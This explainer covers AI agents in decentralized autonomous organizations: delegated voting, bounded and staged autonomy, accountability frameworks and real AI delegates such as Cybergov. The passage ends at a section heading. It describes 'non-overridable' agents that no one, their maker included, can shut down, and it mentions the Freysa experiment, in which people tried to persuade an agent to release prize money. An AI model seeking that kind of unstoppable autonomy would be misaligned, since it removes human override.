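# Combining AI agents with decentralized governance: bounded and progressive autonomy

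## DAOs, AI agents and the designs between them

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) makes decisions by member vote and keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. DAOs govern lending markets, exchanges, research funds and online communities, and some have run systems worth billions of dollars. A chronic problem is that most members do not vote. Since the mid-2010s, technologists have proposed handing part of the work to artificial intelligence, which might summarize proposals, vote for absent members, or move money within limits that the members set. Their designs differ in how much they leave to the software and in who, if anyone, can stop it.

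### Blockchains, contracts and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each holds a copy, and all follow the same procedure to agree on which transactions come next, so no single operator can secretly rewrite an entry. Many blockchains also run programs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, classes blockchains as one kind of "trusted computer", a system that gives outsiders good reason to believe a program ran as written. Blockchains are also hard to take offline. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had several.

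In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, a terminology guide, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) explained smart contracts with the example of a client who wants a website and puts $500 into a contract. When the developer reports that the site is finished and the client agrees, the contract releases the money. The developer can also quit and give up the claim. If the two disagree, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. The program holds the $500 throughout, so neither side has to trust the other with it, but the judge is still a person. Buterin reserved the term "smart contract" for arrangements with a fixed number of parties, but it now covers nearly any program on a blockchain.

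A DAO combines many such programs with a way of voting. It issues governance tokens, which people can usually buy and sell, and in the most common scheme each token carries one vote. A member with 10,000 tokens therefore outvotes 99 members with 100 tokens each. Critics call this plutocratic, and some DAOs have tried other rules. Under quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so the large holder gets 100 votes, each small holder gets 10, and eleven small holders can outvote the large one. But the large holder can split the tokens evenly among 100 accounts with 10 votes each, for a total of 1,000, which beats the 990 votes of all 99 small holders. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a review of research on AI agents and blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) expect this weakness to become acute once agents can open accounts cheaply.

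Many DAOs also let members assign their voting power to a delegate, who votes on their behalf. The mechanism does not require the delegate to be human.

### One decision, from proposal to execution

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service, and a member thinks one of the tokens it accepts as collateral has become too risky. The member raises the concern on a forum, where others debate it, and may then run a trial poll on Snapshot, a platform that collects votes off the blockchain so voters don't pay transaction fees.

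If the poll goes well, the member submits a formal proposal to the governor contract, the smart contract that counts binding votes. The proposal includes the exact instruction the blockchain will run, in this case to stop new loans against the token. Voting stays open for several days. The proposal passes if voters use enough tokens to meet a minimum, called the quorum, and cast more tokens for it than against it.

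The approved instruction then enters a timelock, a mandatory delay before execution. During the delay, members who dislike the result can withdraw their money, and a programmer who spots a fault in the code can warn others. When the delay ends, someone sends the transaction that triggers the instruction, and the contract stops the loans without needing a manager's approval.

Few DAOs are this automatic. Allen and colleagues note that many keep their treasuries in multi-signature wallets, which require several trusted people to sign before money can move. Many also have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud or a takeover. The blockchains Tezos and Polkadot tie votes on their rules closely to the code. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, such votes can help people coordinate, but no program enforces the result.

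### Why DAOs turn to AI

Cong and colleagues found that participation in DAO votes averaged only 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power (summarized in Xia and colleagues). Messias and colleagues studied more than 370 proposals at Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange, and found that as few as three to five voters could settle most votes. In *Slaying the Dragon*, Kitzler and Haslhofer (2025) count low participation and the concentration of tokens among the main challenges for DAOs.

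Small token holders often stay away from votes because a proposal may run to many pages and include code or a financial risk model. Someone with $200 of tokens could spend an evening on it and still have almost no chance of changing the result. An AI system that reads the proposal and explains it, or votes according to the member's stated wishes, removes nearly all of this work.

Sending agents to vote helps with turnout more than with concentration, because a small holder who votes through an agent still has little voting power. Xia and colleagues warn that if many people delegate to the same capable agent, power could end up in fewer hands than before. Proposal managers may also have interests of their own. Cong and colleagues found that they earned returns 9.5% above the market around the time proposals appeared, which suggests insider trading.

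Speed is another concern. In *The Future of DAOs Is Powered by AI*, Aragon describes DAO governance as cumbersome and slow, though the company makes software for DAOs and so has a commercial interest in the topic. It proposes that members delegate their tokens to an AI agent. The agent might approve only proposals that have been through a seven-day timelock, or reject any proposal to create more governance tokens, since new tokens dilute the power of existing ones.

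This remedy is only partial. An AI delegate can vote within seconds and keep a proposal from failing for lack of a quorum, but the voting period and the timelock stay the same length, and the price of a collateral token can collapse in an hour. To respond as fast as the market moves, a DAO has to let something act without a separate vote on each action, which gives it much more power than a delegated vote does.

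### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model receives a goal, breaks it into steps and calls a tool, such as a price feed or a digital wallet. It then reads the result and chooses the next step. In a DAO, an agent might read a proposal, inspect its code, simulate its effects and sign a vote.

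Automation on blockchains predates AI agents. Xia and colleagues trace it from scripts with fixed rules, through machine-learning systems that flagged problems for people to deal with, to agents that carry out many steps themselves. Each generation could do more than the last but was harder to check. An engineer can prove that a simple script matches its specification. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards.

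Errors can be expensive when AI agents act on a blockchain. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a blockchain with an ordinary web service such as a weather site, where an agent's mistake results in a wrong forecast. A mistaken blockchain transaction can mean a permanent loss because the ledger has no undo function. Anyone who has the private key that authorizes transactions can spend the funds. Pending transactions are also often public, so other traders can see what an agent is about to do and profit by trading first.

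### Deciding for itself and resisting a stop

People call both smart contracts and AI agents "autonomous", but Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word. A system has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than on rules someone wrote in advance. It has *execution autonomy* if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down.

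A system can have either one without the other. A smart contract with no administrator and no way to change its code might send one token to a certain address every time someone calls it. It exercises no judgment, but nobody can stop it while the blockchain runs and the tokens last. Buterin used the computer virus as an example of a simple program that copies itself between machines without anyone intending it to. A powerful AI agent trading all day from a rented server could make thousands of choices that nobody specified in advance, but an administrator can shut the server down in a moment.

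Giving that agent a wallet lets it make payments without a person approving each one, which Allen and colleagues call automation. The wallet doesn't make the agent smarter or the server harder to switch off, so it changes less than promoters often claim.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user, and treats it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A DAO could use a model capable of running its whole treasury only to write summaries. The useful question on the first scale is therefore how much a system decides in its actual job, and on the second, who could stop it and with how much effort.

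### Two early texts

Both scales have roots in Buterin's 2014 guide, which sorted organizations by where they put people and where they put automation. In a "decentralized organization", people made the decisions and code carried them out. A DAO made decisions for itself but hired people for tasks it could not do. Buterin described this as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", whereas a full AI would need no people at the center or the edges.

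He admitted that the line between a decentralized organization and a DAO was hard to draw, and offered a test based on what happens when a majority of members band together to steer the organization. This is how a decentralized organization should work, but in a DAO it is a bug that allows an attack. By this test, most organizations now called DAOs are not DAOs, because their token holders vote on what to do.

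Even Bitcoin, his nearest example of the real thing, qualified only imperfectly. In 2013 one version of its software accepted a block that another rejected, and the ledger split in two. The operators of the big mining pools, which supply the computing power behind Bitcoin, met in an online chat and agreed to abandon one branch. Six hours later the other branch had overtaken it. Users accepted this as legitimate, so people could intervene in a system that supposedly ran itself.

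Trent McConaghy, who worked in AI research for nearly twenty years before moving to blockchains, wrote about combining AI with DAOs in essays from 2016. The excerpts in *AI DAOs Part I II* define an "AI DAO" as a DAO that uses AI, or an AI that runs on decentralized computers. The AI could sit at the edges of the smart contract or at its center, or complex behavior could emerge from a swarm of simple agents. He imagined an "ArtDAO" that would generate pictures, sell them, keep the proceeds and make more. He thought people might be unable to control such a system once it was running.

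In his easiest route, a token holder delegates their vote to another smart contract. At first, that contract could approve every proposal. Later versions might vote at random, then apply a weighted formula, then use a neural network. Each step gives the contract more to decide, but the holder can keep the same power to take the vote back.

### Six designs

The designs now under discussion fall into six groups.

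| Design | What the AI decides | How hard it is to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing binding; it explains or recommends, and members vote | Easy: members can ignore it |
| AI delegate | How to cast the votes that members assign to it | Fairly easy, if members can take their votes back in time |
| Bounded action | When and how to act inside fixed limits | Depends on who can pause it or revoke its permissions |
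| Staged autonomy | More after a good record, less after a bad one | Depends on who controls the move between stages |
| Divided powers | One part of a task, while other agents or people handle the rest | Depends on whether one part can block another |
| Non-overridable agent | Whatever its code, tools and funds allow | Very hard: no single party can do it, its maker included |

An AI delegate is an agent that votes on behalf of members. An agent with bounded autonomy can act without case-by-case approval, but only within limits it cannot change. The firmest limits are on-chain, where a smart contract enforces them. Under progressive autonomy, listed in the table as "staged", the limits widen or narrow according to the agent's record.

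The rows are not ordered from weak AI to strong AI. A non-overridable agent could be a very simple program, because its position on the second scale defines it. Staged autonomy and divided powers are ways of arranging the other designs, and a DAO could use both at once. For example, it could let one agent propose trades and a second block them, then raise the first agent's spending limit after a good quarter.

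Xia and colleagues use a shorter list of three classes. Assistive agents analyze data and make recommendations. Semi-autonomous agents carry out transactions within bounded permissions. Fully autonomous agents plan and act independently, manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval. An AI delegate fits best in the second class, because its vote can move money even if the agent has no direct access to the treasury. An agent under staged autonomy might pass through all three classes.

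The problem with the third class, "fully autonomous," is that it describes what an agent does without approval but not whether anyone can stop it. Xia and colleagues give the example of Billy Bets, an agent that places sports bets around the clock with no human intervention. Such an agent would be "fully autonomous" whether it ran on a company's server, where one employee could turn it off, or on a network where nobody could. They separately classify agents by trust model, and one category covers agents run by a trusted operator. That operator could probably shut the agent down, but the category is meant to describe how users know that the agent is working correctly.

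In practice, the designs are much further developed for trading than for governance. Xia and colleagues count dozens of trading agents already at work in decentralized finance, most of them semi-autonomous, with almost no formal analysis of how they might fail. The review covers five research systems for AI in DAO governance, all from 2024 and 2025, and none had run in a working DAO with real stakes. None of the 20 commercial agent projects in the review dealt with governance directly.

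## What accountability requires of a design

To decide whether to give an agent a task, the members of a DAO need to know how much it decides and how hard it would be to stop. They also need to know what happens after a bad decision, and whether anyone has to answer for it and put it right. Political scientists studied this problem in governments long before DAOs existed, and philosophers had taken it up for computers by the 1990s.

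### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, because he thought the word had become a loose term of praise. The actor (a person or an organization) has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which might be a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, which critics accused of an accountability deficit.

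This excludes much of what is usually called accountability. An agency that publishes a report voluntarily is not being held accountable, since it had no obligation to publish. A press release to the public doesn't count either, because no particular body can question the agency about it. Bovens also agreed with scholars who say the actor must face possible consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but if it never could, the actor would only be volunteering information. The consequence can be a fine, a lost job, bad publicity or a veto. Someone other than the forum can also impose it. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only investigate and recommend, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

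An actor can be accountable to a forum that didn't delegate power to it. A parliament questions ministers about the power it delegated to them, but a court can also judge officials it didn't hire. Token holders are therefore an obvious forum for an agent they authorized, but others are possible.

### What a public ledger leaves out

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, split accountability into five dimensions: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. He studied ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, and argued that its leaders struggled because people expected different kinds of accountability from them, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

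His list shows how little accountability a blockchain provides. Suppose a DAO's agent sends $3,000 from the treasury to an outside address. The payment is transparent because anyone can look up the amount, the time and both addresses. Liability means that someone faces consequences, and the ledger imposes none. Controllability means that the members can get the agent to do what they want. If they wanted the money to go to a security audit, a record of the payment won't get it back.

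Responsibility, in Koppell's sense, means following the rules. The payment broke no rule in the code, or the contract would have rejected it. But the DAO may also have a written policy against paying members' relatives, and an address doesn't reveal whether its owner is one. Responsiveness means meeting the needs of the people the DAO serves, and the ledger doesn't record whether the payment did. Even the transparency is partial, because a ledger entry usually omits the documents the agent read and the instructions it was given.

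Bovens cited Koppell's list as an example of a concept too broad to test, since its parts have no common scale. He regarded transparency as a tool for accountability and responsiveness as a standard for judging conduct. Control is wider than accountability, because a direct order can control an official without requiring them to justify anything. His narrow definition works better for deciding whether anyone is accountable at all. Koppell's list is more useful for answering the common claim that a DAO must be accountable because everything it does is on-chain.

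### Many hands

A forum has to find an actor before it can question them. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who did what. Some of those officials may also have left by the time the policy fails.

Bovens described four ways for a forum to assign responsibility for an organization's conduct. It can hold the organization itself to account, summon the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each member by their own contribution. All four are harder in a DAO, which may have no legal entity to sue and no chief executive to summon. Blaming every token holder would include people who voted against the proposal at issue, and Bovens considered collective blame hard to reconcile with modern ideas of justice. Judging individuals is the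 fairest method, but it requires the most information, and a DAO's contributors may be identifiable only by their blockchain addresses.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that developers dismissed bugs as inevitable, people blamed the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, argues that machine learning has made all four barriers higher.

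Decentralized agents divide responsibility among more parties. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine the infrastructure under such an agent layer by layer and find that accountability "evaporates" on the way up, because every operator has a reasonable excuse. A cable company can't inspect encrypted traffic. The validators who process a blockchain's transactions follow the protocol, whatever a payment is for. Someone who rents out a machine with a sealed hardware enclave can't see what the program inside is doing. The agent itself is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

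The argument is strongest for agents whose makers have given up control. If an agent has an ordinary operator, that person chose the model, wrote its instructions and pays for its server, so a forum can start with them.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

In a typical case of many hands, several people contributed to the harm, but outsiders can't tell how much each is responsible for. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised a more troubling possibility, that nobody is responsible at all. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, so a user who runs it as specified takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

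This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody can predict its behavior well enough to write the manual. Matthias imagined an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and since the elevator learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that its traditional ideas could not bridge.

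*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to learning systems is one of four, and that learning is only one of the causes. A bureaucracy without any AI can produce these gaps too.

- A *culpability gap* is the kind Matthias described: something goes wrong, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A *moral accountability gap* means that people can't explain their own actions to one another. A doctor might rely on a diagnostic system and be unable to give the patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
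- A *public accountability gap* means that public bodies can't explain their decisions to a forum. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not disclose why their software had made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits.
- An *active responsibility gap* opens before any harm occurs. The people who build or run a system don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfill it.

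A DAO could close one of these gaps without closing the others. For instance, it might insure every user against loss but have nobody who can tell a user why the agent turned them down.

### Königs's reply

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps deserve so much worry. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame because she was careless, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. Someone who deliberately uses a machine to do harm is also to blame. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care and meant no harm, and Königs complains that nobody has specified when this happens.

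On Königs's account, careless people don't escape blame, which answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that people who can escape it will take less care. Königs adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they were not to blame.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about the definition of "gap". Königs had already noted that some people define a gap as a problem, in which case he would say there are no gaps.

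A more serious difficulty is how much he leaves out. He sets aside the problem of many hands, and his engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, which is rarely how a DAO works. She also took no care, so she is easy to judge. A developer who tested an agent on 500 old grant applications and still missed a type of fraud is much harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci made this point against earlier writers who compared AI accidents to collapsing bridges. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but the dispute is over whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

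Before an agent starts work, a DAO's members can decide who will answer for it, what precautions that person must take, and who pays if the precautions fail. They can do this without first settling the philosophical debate about responsibility.

### Six questions

These debates suggest six questions to ask about a decision that an agent makes.

The inquiry starts with the *answerable party* because Bovens's definition requires an actor, and the problem of many hands shows what happens without a clear one. It then turns to the *mandate*, because a forum can't tell a breach from a permitted choice that turned out badly unless someone set limits. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, want people to define and write down an agent's objectives so that responsibility remains traceable to humans. They also want humans to lead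 audits, which require a usable *record*. The duty to give a forum an *explanation* comes from Bovens.

*Override* needs its own question because Bovens treated accountability as something that mostly happens after an action. That may be too late for an irreversible payment, and Almeida and colleagues point out that agents act faster than people can review their actions. For Hu and Rong, the main question is who can "decisively intervene" when something has to stop.

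The *remedy* question covers both compensating the victim and punishing the person responsible. One can happen without the other, since insurance can compensate a victim at no cost to the person responsible, and a fine can leave the victim with nothing.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable party: who answers for the decision? | A named person or organization that accepted the role and that a forum can reach | A team name, or "the community" |
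| Mandate: who authorized it, and within what limits? | The vote or contract that assigned the task, with limits specific enough to break | A mission statement |
| Record: can an outsider reconstruct it? | An outsider's successful reconstruction of a past decision from the stored inputs, instructions, model version and transactions | The ledger entry alone |
| Explanation: must someone explain it to a body that can judge? | A rule that obliges the answerable party to reply, and a body with the power to question and rule | A discussion board where staff reply if they like |
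| Override: can someone stop or reverse it in time? | A timed test in which an authorized person acts before the harm is final | A pause button that nobody has tried |
| Remedy: can the injured get compensation, and does the responsible party bear a cost? | Money set aside, a way for outsiders to claim it, and a penalty that the responsible party can't dodge | A promise to consider refunds |

### One type of decision at a time

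The answers apply to a type of decision, such as paying grants below a certain size, and can differ widely within one organization. Hu and Rong describe Freysa, an experiment in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to release a prize. Nobody could overrule the agent's decision about the money, but it had no such power over anything else. They also describe Truth Terminal, which held cryptocurrency and posted on X. X could have suspended its account at any time, but that would not have affected the cryptocurrency. A single grade for a whole organization would average decisions that someone can stop with decisions that nobody can stop.

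The assessment also has to include people outside the DAO. Cooper and colleagues argue that anyone harmed through someone's blameworthy action deserves a place in the forum, in person or through a representative. In a lending DAO, that could include a borrower who owns no governance tokens. If the token holders are the only forum, the borrower has no voice, and the members judging the case may have profited from the action. Asking outsiders for their views before a decision doesn't solve this. Bovens classes that as consultation, which lacks the judgment and consequences that accountability requires.

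To use the questions, an assessor names the type of decision, lists the people it could hurt and looks for evidence on each question. Each answer can be yes, partly or no, and the assessor should not assume a yes without evidence. The assessor also should not add up the answers, because an excellent record can't make up for having no one to question about it. A design has an accountability gap if no identifiable party can be made to answer for a decision, and an incapacitation gap if the responsible party is known but acting against them would not stop the system.

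### A DAO that pays small grants

Suppose a DAO pays people to translate free-software manuals. Its members have voted to let an AI agent award grants of up to $500 each and $10,000 a month in total, and a smart contract enforces both limits. In the same vote, they required each translation to be the applicant's own work.

A member named Ines has agreed to serve as grants officer. She has put down a $2,000 deposit, and she alone can cancel a payment during the 48 hours before it goes out. She must also answer questions from a three-person panel. Past applicants, who need not own tokens, choose one of its members. The panel can compensate people from a $15,000 reserve and take money from Ines's deposit. For each grant, the DAO publishes the application, the agent's instructions, the model version and the agent's written assessment.

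The people at risk are the members, whose money the agent spends; applicants it wrongly rejects; and translators whose work someone else might submit. One Monday the agent approves $400 for a Portuguese translation. Tomás, who has never been involved with the DAO, recognizes the text as his own.

Ines is answerable for the grant. The mandate is clear, and the grant violates it. The contract didn't block the grant because its code can check an amount but not authorship. Tomás can use the published file to show that the agent never compared the text with translations already online. The panel can make Ines explain why she ran the agent without that check. She can't describe everything that happened inside the model, but the panel is judging her decision to rely on it.

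Tomás complains 20 hours after the approval, and Ines cancels the payment with 28 hours to spare. If he had noticed a week later, the money would have been gone, but the panel could still have compensated him from the reserve and charged Ines's deposit.

Five of the answers are yes. The answer for override is only "partly", because it depends on someone spotting the problem within two days. That is probably good enough for small grants, since losses are capped at $10,000 a month and backed by a larger reserve. It would not justify letting the same agent award $50,000 grants, which would be a different type of decision and need a separate assessment.

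In a variation of this case, Ines resigned in the spring and took her deposit with her, and the DAO never replaced her. The agent, the contract and the published files are unchanged, and grants still go out every week. The design still meets the mandate and record requirements, but nobody answers for the grants, the panel has no one to question, and nobody can cancel the payment when Tomás complains. The panel can compensate him from the reserve, but that is the members' money, and no responsible party pays.

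The design now has an accountability gap, and the DAO should suspend the agent until someone takes the job. The DAO could also have guarded against a vacancy by writing the contract to block payments unless the officer sent a confirmation every 30 days. The grants would then have stopped within a month of Ines's departure, even if nobody had noticed she was gone.

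## AI that advises voters or votes for them

The grants agent in the translation example could pay out money unless someone stopped it. An advisory system can only make recommendations, and nothing happens until people vote. An AI delegate falls in between, because its vote counts but it usually needs other votes on the same side to win.

### From a proposal to advice

When the lending DAO votes on whether to stop new loans against a risky token, an advisory system first fetches the text of the proposal. A carefully designed system also fetches the instruction that the blockchain will run if the proposal passes. The system then retrieves context, such as the forum debate, earlier votes on the same token and recent prices. A language model turns this into a summary or a recommendation with reasons, which the member reads before voting.

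An early error carries through to the end. If the search misses a forum post in which an engineer explained why the token's price feed is unreliable, the summary will omit it too but still read smoothly. Members can check the summary against its sources, but those who most need a summary don't have time to do so.

Jansen and Verdot report in *QOC DAO* (2025) that Chen and colleagues built an adviser of this kind whose recommendations matched about 97% of past human decisions. Simulations suggested that it could raise turnout by around 40%. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about why people don't vote, so a trial with real voters could produce a quite different result.

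Several such tools have struggled to stay in business. x23.ai summarized proposals and tracked delegates across 29 DAOs before it closed in September 2025. GovGPT, which a software firm built for the Optimism Collective with a one-time grant, is still online. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, attributes the closures mainly to a lack of funding, since DAOs resist paying for a service that everyone can use.

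### Scoring a proposal by criteria

After an ordinary vote, a rejected applicant learns the tally but not the reason. Jansen and Verdot want to fix this with the question-option-criteria method (QOC), which they borrow from research on design decisions. The DAO states a question, lists the possible answers, and agrees on criteria with weights. Someone then scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion. The total for an option *o* is

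S(o) = Σ wⱼ × e(o, j)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and e(o, j) is the option's score on it. The highest total wins.

Suppose a DAO is deciding whether to fund a wallet app. It gives mission a weight of 50, feasibility 30 and cost 20. "Yes" scores 80, 60 and 30, and "no" scores 40, 70 and 90. The weighted totals are 6,400 for yes and 5,900 for no, so the DAO funds the app. If it had moved ten points of weight from mission to cost, the totals would have been 5,900 for yes and 6,400 for no. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a good deal of power over the result, even if they never score a proposal.

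In a group, the method averages everyone's scores, and a DAO can weight them by voting power. The method can also discard scores far from the average to limit manipulation, but this could also discard the score of the only member who noticed a security flaw.

Jansen and Verdot want DAOs to begin with human scorers. AI agents would then score each proposal from the viewpoints of different stakeholder groups, with members still making the decision. In the last step, the agents' total score would determine the decision. To test the idea, they had three OpenAI models judge 102 past proposals from PowerDAO, which had accepted 70 of them. They calculated a penalty for each model, counting 10 points when it approved a proposal the DAO had rejected and 1 point when it rejected one the DAO had accepted. The last two rows below apply the same calculation to programs that don't read the proposals.

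| Judge | Proposals approved | Agreement with the DAO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 66.7% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 54.9% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52.0% | 76 |
| Approve everything | 102 | 68.6% | 320 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 31.4% | 70 |

Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's strictness may suit a DAO that fears bad approvals. But a program that rejected everything would have cost less than GPT-5, and one that approved everything would have agreed with the DAO more often than any of the models. GPT-5 wasn't guessing, since the DAO had accepted 24 of the 27 proposals that GPT-5 approved, a higher rate than in the whole set. The test can't show whether GPT-5 was too harsh on the other 46 proposals that the DAO accepted or the DAO was too generous.

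### Schneider's change of mind

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider describes how he reluctantly came to support giving AI a larger role than advice. He opposes "implicit feudalism", the practice of letting whoever runs an online community's server rule the community. He had long favored "modular politics", in which a program holds the administrator's powers and members plug in rules, such as a vote to remove a moderator. The program had to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so that nobody with technical skills could manipulate it.

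He doubted that AI would help, because he thought bots that summarize debates mostly shift people's effort from governing to managing bots, and that the models bring biases from their training. Then he read the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long essay in plain language, and watched people let agents run their computers through a program called OpenClaw. These led him to think a community could write down its rules and values in ordinary words and have a bot with administrator powers carry them out. Members who can't program could then read and amend the rules. He would still allow fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides the bot.

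Schneider is probably right that plain language would open rule-making to more people. The weakness is that whoever runs the server can change the bot's instructions or swap the model, which brings back the problem he started with. He also offers no trial in a real community. A DAO can avoid part of the server problem by having smart contracts count votes and release funds, and using AI only for decisions that require judgment.

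### How an AI delegate votes

An AI agent that votes for someone needs instructions that reflect what that person wants. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents on the UOMI Network that vote for token holders according to preset on-chain rules. In Event Horizon, a project that ran voting agents in the Arbitrum DAO, each member instead tells a personal agent in a chat what they broadly want. The agent votes on that basis until told otherwise and reports back to the member.

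Broad instructions quickly become hard to apply. A member might ask her agent to keep the treasury safe and support open-source software. If the DAO then proposes spending 2% of the treasury on an open-source library, her instructions give reasons to vote either way. The agent can ask her, abstain or guess, but only guessing saves her time.

Cybergov, an AI delegate on the Polkadot blockchain, votes without asking members for their preferences. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, its developer, Karim, proposed using three language models with different directives. "Balthazar" focuses on Polkadot's growth, "Caspar" on the health of its treasury and "Melchior" on security and decentralization. The system votes yes or no only if at least two of the three agree, and otherwise abstains.

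*Cybergov V0*, his later write-up, describes a vote from start to finish. A program checks for new proposals every hour and stores the text. A neutral model cleans up the text, and the three voting models then assess it on a public server belonging to GitHub, a code-hosting company. The system computes a hash of the inputs and outputs, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. An account with limited powers submits the vote and the hash, while the key to the main account stays on a device with no internet connection. The system then publishes its reasons.

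Karim concedes that he could forge the inputs, but says others would be able to detect it. If a proposal relies heavily on outside links, Cybergov abstains, because someone could change the linked pages later. When he tested it with a proposal to build a forest on the moon, all three models voted no. Cybergov's published reasons from a real vote show that Caspar abstained on a notice that only corrected an earlier submission and asked for no money.

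These safeguards help an outsider establish which files led to which vote, but not whether the vote was wise. Karim says the system can judge whether a proposal looks good, which is easier than judging whether the applicant will deliver.

### Taking the vote back

A token holder can normally end a delegation with a single transaction. But many DAOs record voting power when a vote opens, so ending a delegation during a vote affects only votes that open later.

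Event Horizon's case was slower because the DAO had lent the votes. Arbitrum had delegated 7 million ARB, its governance token, to a pool meant to bring more people into governance. According to Shreves, the pool attracted only about 10 to 15 voters per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants. The team then moved to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal, although the DAO had agreed to support human voters.

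In May 2025, *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked members whether to leave the delegation alone, cut it to 100,000 ARB or wind it down. A delegate in the discussion objected that nobody knew what values guided the agents or where to find their voting record, but added that Event Horizon had done the DAO no harm. The cut won the most support in a vote that drew a little over 3% of the eligible tokens, and the DAO's wallet managers began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the same thread. Shreves writes that the delegation expired without renewal, which leaves out that members had voted to take back nearly all of it.

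### Which systems vote for real

Event Horizon and Cybergov had both cast real votes by May 2026, unlike the five research systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed that month.

The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, delegated voting power to two AI agents, Cybergov and GoverNoun. Each received 200,000 DOT in voting power, plus 5,000 KSM on the sister network Kusama, according to yay.oi's *DV Rebooted* (2025). Three individuals received the same amounts, while seven human-run DAOs received 2 million DOT each. GoverNoun's team planned to add conditional delegation later, according to its *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*, the program's public dashboard, shows that the delegations ran from September 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. The foundation had said in December that there would be no further round for now, according to Blockchain.News' *Web3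 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (2025).

NEAR, another blockchain, has a more ambitious plan, which Shreves describes as a roadmap from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually an "AI CEO". NEAR's governance system, House of Stake, opened in late 2025, and holders gain voting power by locking up tokens, as NEAR's *About the House of Stake category* explains. In 2026 House of Stake paused its role for officially endorsed delegates and scheduled a season of experiments from April to December. NEAR House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab x House of Stake* announces joint research on AI delegation and promises to bring prototypes to the community. The AI delegates on the roadmap appear to be at the research stage.

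Buterin has proposed giving each member an agent that is trained on their preferences and votes for them without asking every time. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a community sometimes needs to hear from people directly. It also promotes its writers' own voting system, which they had not yet built. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* goes further and considers simulating people who never take part, which would mean inferring views they may never have expressed.

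So far there have been only a few small delegations, most of them short. UOMI's preset agents, the remaining example in recent research, leave the AI less to decide.

### What agreement with past votes can show

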